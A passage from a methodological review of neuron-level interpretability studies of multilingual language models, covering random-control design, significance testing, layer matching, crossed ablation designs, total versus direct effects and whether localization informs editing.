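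where $u_j$ is the second number that the gated neuron computes and $w_{\text{out},j}$ is its output column. Sets of the same size, from the same layers and with similar firing rates, can still produce very different values of $\Delta h$. A study can match the difference $r_j-g_j$, which is simple to calculate, or the length of the whole vector $\Delta h$, which is closer to what later layers receive.

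Matching displacement is particularly important when each neuron's value is replaced with its average over other languages. A typical random neuron has a similar average in every language, so the replacement barely changes its typical value. French neurons are selected because their values on French text are unusual, so the replacement shifts them much more than an ordinary random set. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids this problem by shifting random neurons as far as the selected ones. Shifting the random neurons did only about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected ones, a gap too large to attribute easily to the size of the disturbance. A displacement-matched set can still have the wrong layer profile, so studies should match both.

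Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means shifting the selected neurons towards their average values for one group of speakers. The answers changed steadily as the shift grew, but after correction for multiple tests, steering these neurons did no better than random shifts of the same overall size. The researchers therefore base their claim of selective influence on ablation alone. Without the comparison to random shifts, the steady change could easily have been mistaken for proof that these neurons control the decision.

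Ji and colleagues compared their keystone neurons with random sets of equal size. They count each row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention, as a neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, setting the keystone neurons (0.0072% of the total) to zero lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.3% to 0. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered it only to 70.6%. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score of zero probably means that the model no longer produced usable answers.

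A random set of the same size is a weak comparison here because Ji and colleagues chose the keystone neurons for being consistently active. They report no collapse with high-norm neurons, random neurons selected by module type, or much larger random sets. Another experiment helps rule out the removal of a large constant signal as the main cause. Keystone neurons have large average activations that vary relatively little, so replacing the activations with their average should change them far less than setting them to zero. The model still lost all its accuracy, so it evidently needs their exact values at each token.

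### How many random sets

One random set of neurons gives only one possible result, and another set could be much more harmful to remove. Ji and colleagues report that removing a random set of only about 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's units left its MMLU score unchanged but lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 94.2% to 63.8%. Their main table gives one value per random control and no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether this result is typical.

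The simplest test ranks the tested set among the random ones. If $b$ of $K$ random sets do at least as much damage, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

With $K$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, however extreme the tested set is. For 20 random sets, this is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test at the usual level of 0.05 but not for 24 tests. With the correction that Zhao and colleagues use, seven sets tied at the smallest possible p-value would pass only if that value were at most $0.05\times 7/24$, or 0.0146. This would take at least 68 random sets.

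Wilam tested 16 constructs against 320 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or 0.003115. This is just below 0.05/16, or 0.003125, the threshold that the stricter Holm correction sets for the most extreme of 16 results. At the first checkpoint, 2 constructs did more damage than every random set. At the end of pretraining, 8 did, and all 8 remained significant after the correction.

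In a separate run with 200 random sets, the neuron sets for 14 of the 16 constructs did more damage than the random average at the end of pretraining. Exceeding the average is therefore much easier than exceeding every random set. Wilam bases his main claim on the pattern across the 16 constructs and does not claim an effect for each one. His controls match the tested sets in size but, as he describes them, not in layer or activity. His map shows that the neurons for the `for` loop occur in every layer but are concentrated among neurons he also selected for many other constructs. A control drawn from neurons shared by equally many constructs would show how much of the damage is specific to `for`.

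Most of Wilam's random sets did modest damage, but a few did much more because they happened to include neurons that the model relies on heavily. The standard deviation kept growing as he drew more sets, so he reports the excess damage directly instead of dividing it by the standard deviation.

Random trials can easily miss such tails. Suppose a model has three neurons and removing any one of them does severe damage. A random 5% of all the model's neurons, the size that Wilam used, has a 14% chance of containing at least one of the three, so removing them would do severe damage in about 46 of 320 such sets. A random 0.1% has only a 0.3% chance, so 20 sets of that size would probably all look harmless. A random choice of 6 layers from 24 includes the first layer a quarter of the time, so there is a 24% chance that it never appears in five trials. In that case, Borobia and colleagues could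 easily have reported an average perplexity of a few hundred instead of 41,154.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the limit on the p-value by assuming that the effects of random sets follow a normal distribution. If the random sets have mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, the statistic for a tested set with effect $x$ is

$$t=\frac{x-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

For the first row of the activity table, this is $(1.60-0.05)/(0.60\sqrt{1.05})$, or about 2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The same set had a p-value of 0.033 on the other measure, and the researchers use the larger of the two.

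The weakness of this method is that 20 values are too few to show whether the distribution has a long tail. If it does, the calculated p-values may be too small. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check for normality is weak and add a test that doesn't assume normality. If selection worked no better than chance, about 1 of the 24 tested sets should lie beyond all 20 of its layer-matched controls, but 9 did on each of the two measures. This supports the overall finding, although sets from the same model are not independent.

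The square root in the formula means comparing the tested set with what one new random set might do, and this choice can change the conclusion. Some studies might instead test whether the set differs from the average of the random sets, which is much easier to pass because more draws make the average more precise. By that standard, 21 of the 24 sets would have stood out, including some that had less effect than several of their own controls.

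Treating each speech recording as a separate observation is just as misleading. When Zhao and colleagues applied such a test to the random sets alone, 75% to 95% of them came out as significant. Any two sets of neurons affect individual recordings differently, and with enough recordings even a trivial difference becomes significant, so the relevant sample size is the number of neuron sets.

### What layer matching does not test

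Reporting both a uniform and a layer-matched control separates two sources of damage. If $D(S)$ is the damage from the tested set, $D_L$ the average from layer-matched random sets and $D_U$ the average from uniform ones, then

$$D(S)-D_U=\big[D(S)-D_L\big]+\big[D_L-D_U\big]$$

The first bracket is the extra damage from choosing these neurons over others in the same layers. The second is the effect of drawing neurons from those layers instead of uniformly from the whole model. In the invented model with a fragile top, a tested set that did 0.30 damage would do 0.19 more than the uniform control. Only 0.072 of this would come from the choice of neurons within those layers, and the other 0.118 from their depth.

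Neither part tests the layer profile. The layer-matched control copies the profile of the tested set, so if 67% of the French neurons are in the top quarter, so are 67% of the random ones. If the French neurons in the bottom quarter caused all the extra damage, and those in the top quarter caused no more than random neurons from the same layers, the whole set would still pass the test. A researcher who then attributed the extra damage to the peak at the top would be crediting the wrong neurons. The second bracket also can't support a claim about language, because it comes entirely from neurons chosen at random.

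A set of neurons can also fail the test even though its layers do perform the function. If nearly every neuron in layer 2 helped convert French into a shared representation, disabling random neurons from that layer would do about as much damage as disabling the ones labelled French. The failure would show that the labelled neurons matter no more than others in the layer, but the layer could still be essential for the conversion.

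## Can interventions show what a layer does?

The usual interpretation of a U-shaped profile is that the bottom layers process input in a language and the top layers produce output in it. Removing all of a language's neurons at once can't test either claim, so interventions must treat the layers differently.

### A crossed design

Researchers could remove equal numbers of French neurons from the bottom and top layers in separate runs, then measure how well the model reads and writes French after each. Translation can test the two abilities separately, because translating French into English requires reading French but not writing it, while translating English into French requires the reverse.

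If the usual account is right, the results should look like this invented example. The numbers show how many more points are lost by intervening on the chosen neurons than by intervening on random neurons from the same layers.

| French neurons removed | French into English | English into French |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the bottom layers | 20 | 3 |
| 500 from the top layers | 2 | 25 |

The next results would not support the account:

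| French neurons removed | French into English | English into French |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the bottom layers | 20 | 18 |
| 500 from the top layers | 6 | 5 |

Here the bottom neurons matter more for both tasks, so there is no evidence that they specialise in reading. A study that tested only the bottom neurons on reading and only the top neurons on writing would miss this. It would find losses of 20 and 5 points, and could report that each group has its expected function.

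The important comparison is between the bottom and top neurons within each column, because it's hard to say whether losing 20 points on one test is worse than losing 25 on the other. The pattern is crossed if intervening on the bottom neurons does more damage than intervening on the top ones in one column and less in the other. Rescaling either test can't change that.

The choice of scores can still invalidate the test. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether comprehension and production fail separately in small language models, but withdrew the attempt. In one version, a model comprehended a word if it gave the correct form a higher probability than a competitor, and produced it if the correct form was its most probable next token. The most probable token is always more probable than any one competitor, so a model could never produce a single-token word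 without comprehending it. A later version removed attention heads and whole blocks one at a time and used graded scores. Both scores included the log probability of the same correct word, which explained most of their variation and made the two abilities look linked.

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of scores taken from a model's output can isolate either ability. That conclusion is convincing for two scores that share a target word, but seems too strong for tasks with different inputs and target words, such as the two directions of translation. Those tasks would still share some general ability, which is another reason to look for a crossed pattern and not just for damage.

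*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design for grammar. It compares neurons that matter for rules based on how phrases nest with those that matter for artificial rules based on word position. The researchers removed each set separately and tested the model on both kinds of grammar. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer. The trends were consistent in English and Italian but only sometimes carried over to Japanese. This design separates two functions rather than two groups of layers.

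### Removing neurons from one group of layers

The closest real experiment is in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the speech study in the previous section. They propose that a model converts a question into English, solves it mainly in English, then converts the answer back. To test this, they disabled language-specific neurons in the bottom, middle or top layers of two 32-layer models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

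A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices in attention. A language's set includes each neuron whose removal changes its layer's output by more than a threshold on every document in that language. This rule doesn't require the neuron to matter less in other languages, so the French set can include neurons that also matter for English.

The table shows average scores for languages other than English. XQuAD is a reading test with questions about a passage, and XLSum is a test of summarizing an article in one sentence.

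| Neurons disabled | Vicuna, XQuAD | Vicuna, XLSum | Mistral, XQuAD | Mistral, XLSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 26.6 | 55.6 | 25.8 |
| Language neurons, bottom layers | 46.0 | Not tested | 48.3 | Not tested |
| Language neurons, middle layers | 38.6 | Not tested | 47.0 | Not tested |
| Language neurons, top layers | 52.8 | 25.7 | 54.6 | 24.3 |
| Random neurons, bottom layers | 53.9 | Not tested | 55.5 | Not tested |
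| Random neurons, top layers | Not tested | 26.8 | Not tested | 25.9 |

Disabling the bottom neurons lowers XQuAD scores by 7 to 8 points, while disabling the top neurons lowers them by about 1 point. English accuracy falls by no more than 1 point in either case. This is good evidence that the bottom neurons matter more than the top ones for answering questions in other languages. The middle neurons matter even more, but disabling them also lowers English accuracy, by 17 points in Vicuna and 4 in Mistral. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models solve the task in English.

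The evidence about writing is much weaker. Disabling the language neurons in the top layers lowered the summary scores by only 3% in Vicuna and 6% in Mistral. The score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a summary in the wrong language would score close to zero. The models must therefore have kept writing in the right language most of the time. When the researchers disabled the language neurons in all layers, the scores fell to 0.4 and 0.2. The two tests used somewhat different sets of neurons, because the top-layer test left out those associated with English. But the contrast is so large that there is little reason to think writing in a language takes place in the top two or three layers.

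Nobody disabled the bottom neurons on the summary task, so the table also lacks the result that would complete the crossed pattern. A large drop would be unsurprising, since a model has to read an article before summarising it. XQuAD mixes the two abilities as well, because the model reads the passage and answers in the same language. A further test, on maths problems, disabled the bottom and top neurons together, so it can't separate their effects.

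The random controls contain as many neurons as the tested sets and come from the same group of layers, which is better than drawing them from the whole model. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues don't report matching the controls layer by layer, and they give one value for each control with no measure of spread.

The choice of boundaries between the groups is a more serious problem. The researchers tried several on the Chinese part of XQuAD and kept those that lowered Chinese performance most and English performance least. Chinese is also one of the three languages in the XQuAD averages above, so those averages partly reflect that choice. For German and Spanish alone, the effect is smaller but still present. Disabling the bottom neurons lowers scores by an average of 6.4 points in both models, compared with less than 1 point for the top neurons.

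These trials also show how the damage builds up with depth:

| Bottom layers in which the Chinese neurons were disabled | Vicuna, points lost on Chinese | Mistral, points lost on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| First 6 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| First 8 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

In Vicuna, disabling the selected neurons in the first six layers did almost nothing, and almost all the damage appeared only when the intervention also covered layers 7 and 8. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2 7B, and Tang and colleagues found LLaMA-2 7B's bottom peak almost entirely in the first one or two layers. The two studies selected their neurons differently, and disabling layers 7 and 8 alone might do little, but the result for the "bottom layers" still can't confirm the function of a peak in the first layer.

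### Total and direct effects

Removing an early neuron changes the input to every later layer. So even if the missing test had shown that the bottom neurons matter for reading and not for writing, it wouldn't prove that the bottom layers do the reading.

Researchers distinguish the total effect of an intervention from its direct effect. Let $a$ be the usual activations of the removed neurons and $z(a)$ the resulting activations of everything in later layers. If $L(a,z)$ is the model's loss, then

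$$\text{Total}=L\big(0,z(0)\big)-L\big(a,z(a)\big),\qquad \text{Direct}=L\big(0,z(a)\big)-L\big(a,z(a)\big)$$

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect of removing neurons, which includes how the later layers respond to the change. Measuring the direct effect requires holding the later layers at their original values, so that it includes only what the removed neurons themselves contribute to the final vector.

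In a hypothetical model, removing the bottom French neurons raises the loss on French by 0.50, but by only 0.02 when all later layers are held fixed. Removing the top French neurons also raises it by 0.50, and 0.45 of that remains when later layers are held fixed. Nearly all the damage from removing the bottom neurons therefore passes through later layers. The bottom neurons might convert French words into a shared representation. They might also just signal that the text is French, leaving later layers to do the converting, or keep the residual stream in a range that later layers can handle. All three would produce a large total effect.

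A small direct effect is inconclusive because we should expect one from neurons that read information, whose output is useful only if later layers use it. Ablation is easier to interpret in the last feed-forward block, where a neuron's total and direct effects are the same.

Total damage can also understate a layer's role, since later layers sometimes compensate for the loss. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually recover in later layers from disturbances in early ones. When the researchers primed a model with another language, the neurons that mattered for syntax shifted towards the last layers, and removing random units also did more damage. The effect of removing a layer's neurons may therefore depend on what the model has just read.

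To trace how a change to the bottom neurons does damage, researchers can let the change reach only some of the later components and hold the others fixed. If French comprehension gets worse only when the change reaches layers 10 to 15, those layers use the bottom neurons' output. This would identify a route through the model, which comes closer to explaining the model's behavior than labeling a single layer does.

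Researchers can also restrict an intervention to certain token positions. In the speech study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues did this with the neurons that influence a model's judgement of cognitive impairment. Removing these neurons at the last position, where the model gives its answer, had little effect, while removing them at all earlier positions had almost the same effect as removing them everywhere. Removal had the strongest effects at the question and answer options, which follow the speech or transcript, although this pattern weakened when numbers replaced the letters labelling the options.

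A language study could do the same with French neurons, removing them either at the tokens of a French question or only while the model writes its answer. Removing bottom-layer and top-layer neurons separately in each case would test the usual account more strictly. If that account is right, the bottom neurons should matter mainly at the question and the top neurons mainly during the answer. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because a model also reads its own answer as it writes.

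### The importance of a layer depends on the test

Another way to study a layer is to remove it completely. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers at every depth of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and scored the same general-knowledge test (MMLU) in different ways. When scoring compared the probabilities of the possible answers, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the model had to generate text to reach an answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. The models and questions were the same, so the difference comes from the scoring.

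Removing a layer can do the same harm at every token and still lower accuracy much more on long answers than on short ones. If the removal creates a 1% chance at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer, a model that answers in one token will avoid such a mistake 99% of the time, but a model that writes 200 tokens will avoid one only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}\approx0.13$).

Differences in test format are a particular risk for claims about reading and writing, because comprehension tests often compare a few given answers, while production tests need generated text. If the top layers matter more whenever a model generates text, they could appear to specialise in writing French only because of the test format. The comprehension and production tests in a crossed design should therefore use the same kind of scoring and outputs of similar length.

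Song and colleagues also conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and that reasoning depends on deep ones. Part of this contrast may also come from the scoring, because they compared probabilities to score the retrieval test and a common-sense test, but used generated answers to score GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

A fairer comparison is between the common-sense test and a multiple-choice maths test scored the same way. On the common-sense test, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing middle and late layers made almost no difference. On the maths test, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points, but removing middle layers lowered it too. The task therefore seems to matter too, though less clearly than the summary suggests.

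Which layers are most sensitive also depends on the model. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest drops, more than 50 points in the worst cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper describes shallow and middle layers as the most sensitive in one experiment, and middle and deep layers in another.

Removing neurons instead of layers gives a similar contrast. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B on each task in English, then set one language's LAPE neurons to zero. In one task, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other, XQuAD, is scored here by the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly.

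| Model and language | XNLI, before | XNLI, after | XQuAD, before | XQuAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero does not significantly degrade performance, which is true for XNLI but not for these results on XQuAD. Most LAPE neurons in both models are in the later layers, so the contrast fits the idea that late layers matter more for writing an answer than for understanding a text. It fits equally well with the idea that exact matching is a more fragile test. The researchers also zeroed neurons in all layers together, so we can't attribute the result to the late layers.

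### Controlling an answer and holding information

A set of neurons can control what a model does without holding most of the relevant information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues showed that some small sets steer the judgements in the speech study. To find out how much information about a speaker the selected neurons carry, they then trained a linear classifier, or readout, to detect impairment from the neurons' average activations.

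AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Readouts from the selected neurons reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But readouts from matched random neurons and from all neurons did about as well. Even a classifier that used only the words in the transcripts reached 0.91.

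With eight neurons, the highest-ranked selected neurons beat random ones by 0.118 on average. The gap shrank to 0.041 with 32 neurons and mostly disappeared with 128 to 512. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Information about impairment is therefore spread widely through the models, while control over the answer is concentrated in fewer neurons.

A classifier that identifies French from the neurons in layer 28 doesn't show that the model uses that information there. Even when an intervention shows that certain neurons control an answer, other neurons may also contain the information behind it.

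The study also shows that neurons can control a model's answers in only a limited way. For the four strongest sets, adding the same constant to every speaker's score explains 61% to 91% of the change after removal. The order of the speakers stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The neurons mainly affect how likely a model is to answer "impaired", and have much less effect on how it ranks the speakers.

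French neurons could work in the same way. Removing them might make a model less likely to choose French without harming its ability to write French once it has started. Gurgurov and colleagues found evidence of such a choice in *Language Arithmetics*. When they switched off the neurons for the dominant languages one after another, the models switched to the next most probable language instead of simply producing nonsense.

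They could also change the output language deliberately. In Llama-3.1-8B, they silenced the neurons for the question's language and added the usual activations of another language's neurons. With the largest neuron sets they tried, the model answered in the chosen language 55% of the time. This shows control over the choice of language, but they changed the whole set at once. Repeating the test with only the neurons in layers 17 to 28, and then with only the rest, would show which layers provide that control. A study could also supply the first few French words of an answer and measure how well the model continues, which would separate choosing French from writing it.

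### Does the right location make editing easier?

Even a method that correctly finds where a model keeps a fact or a language may not show where to change the model to alter that fact or improve that language. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original internal state at one layer at a time. The layers where this brings the answer back are the supposed location of the fact. They found that this location does not predict which layer is best to edit.

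One reply is that causal tracing is used to find where information passes through the unedited model, which may not be where an edit has the desired effect. For example, a model could retrieve "Dublin" in its early layers, and an edit in a later layer could still replace it with "Cork", even though the later layer never held the original fact.

This reply is right that failed editing doesn't refute a claim about location, but by the same reasoning, successful editing doesn't confirm one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite successful fine-tuning as further support for their account of the layers. They trained only the language-specific neurons of Mistral-7B, using 400 documents per language. Average scores in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, while training random neurons brought no gain. But English scores rose by 3.5 points, more than in any of the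 four languages, although the training text contained no English. If training Swahili neurons improves English, the gain can't come only from a part of the model reserved for Swahili.

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 12 less common languages. They selected neurons with LAPE, trained only those neurons' weights on up to 100 million tokens per language, and compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

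| Test | Before training | Random neurons trained | Language neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES translation into English | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| FLORES translation from English | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| OPUS translation into English | 19.6 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| OPUS translation from English | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |

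Training language neurons raised the reported overall average from 29.6 to 33.0, while training random neurons raised it only to 29.9. More than 90% of the gap between the two results comes from the last two tests, where training random neurons made the model worse. In translation, training random neurons worked almost as well. The main advantage of training language neurons is therefore that it does less damage to other abilities. Results on general tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, support this. The average was 63.1 before training, 63.0 after training language neurons and 58.8 after training random neurons.

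The random neurons came evenly from all layers, while most of the language neurons are in the upper layers. Training upper-layer neurons might do less damage regardless of which ones are chosen, and only a control using random neurons with the same distribution across layers could rule this out. The translation results also offer little support for the idea that top layers specialise in writing. Training the language neurons scored 0.7 and 0.3 points higher than training random ones when the model wrote in the less common language, and 0.4 points higher and 0.2 lower when it read that language.

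Mondal and colleagues found no benefit from choosing language neurons to train. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 English examples of XNLI, updating the neurons for English, for the target language or for both. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and updating random neurons gave similar results.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every condition, which could have produced all the improvement possible on the task. They trained on English text, which gives little training signal to Vietnamese neurons that rarely fire on English. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues trained on text in the target language and left the attention layers unchanged. Their result shows that LAPE can find useful neurons to train under those conditions, but like successful editing, it doesn't establish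 what those neurons or their layers did before training.
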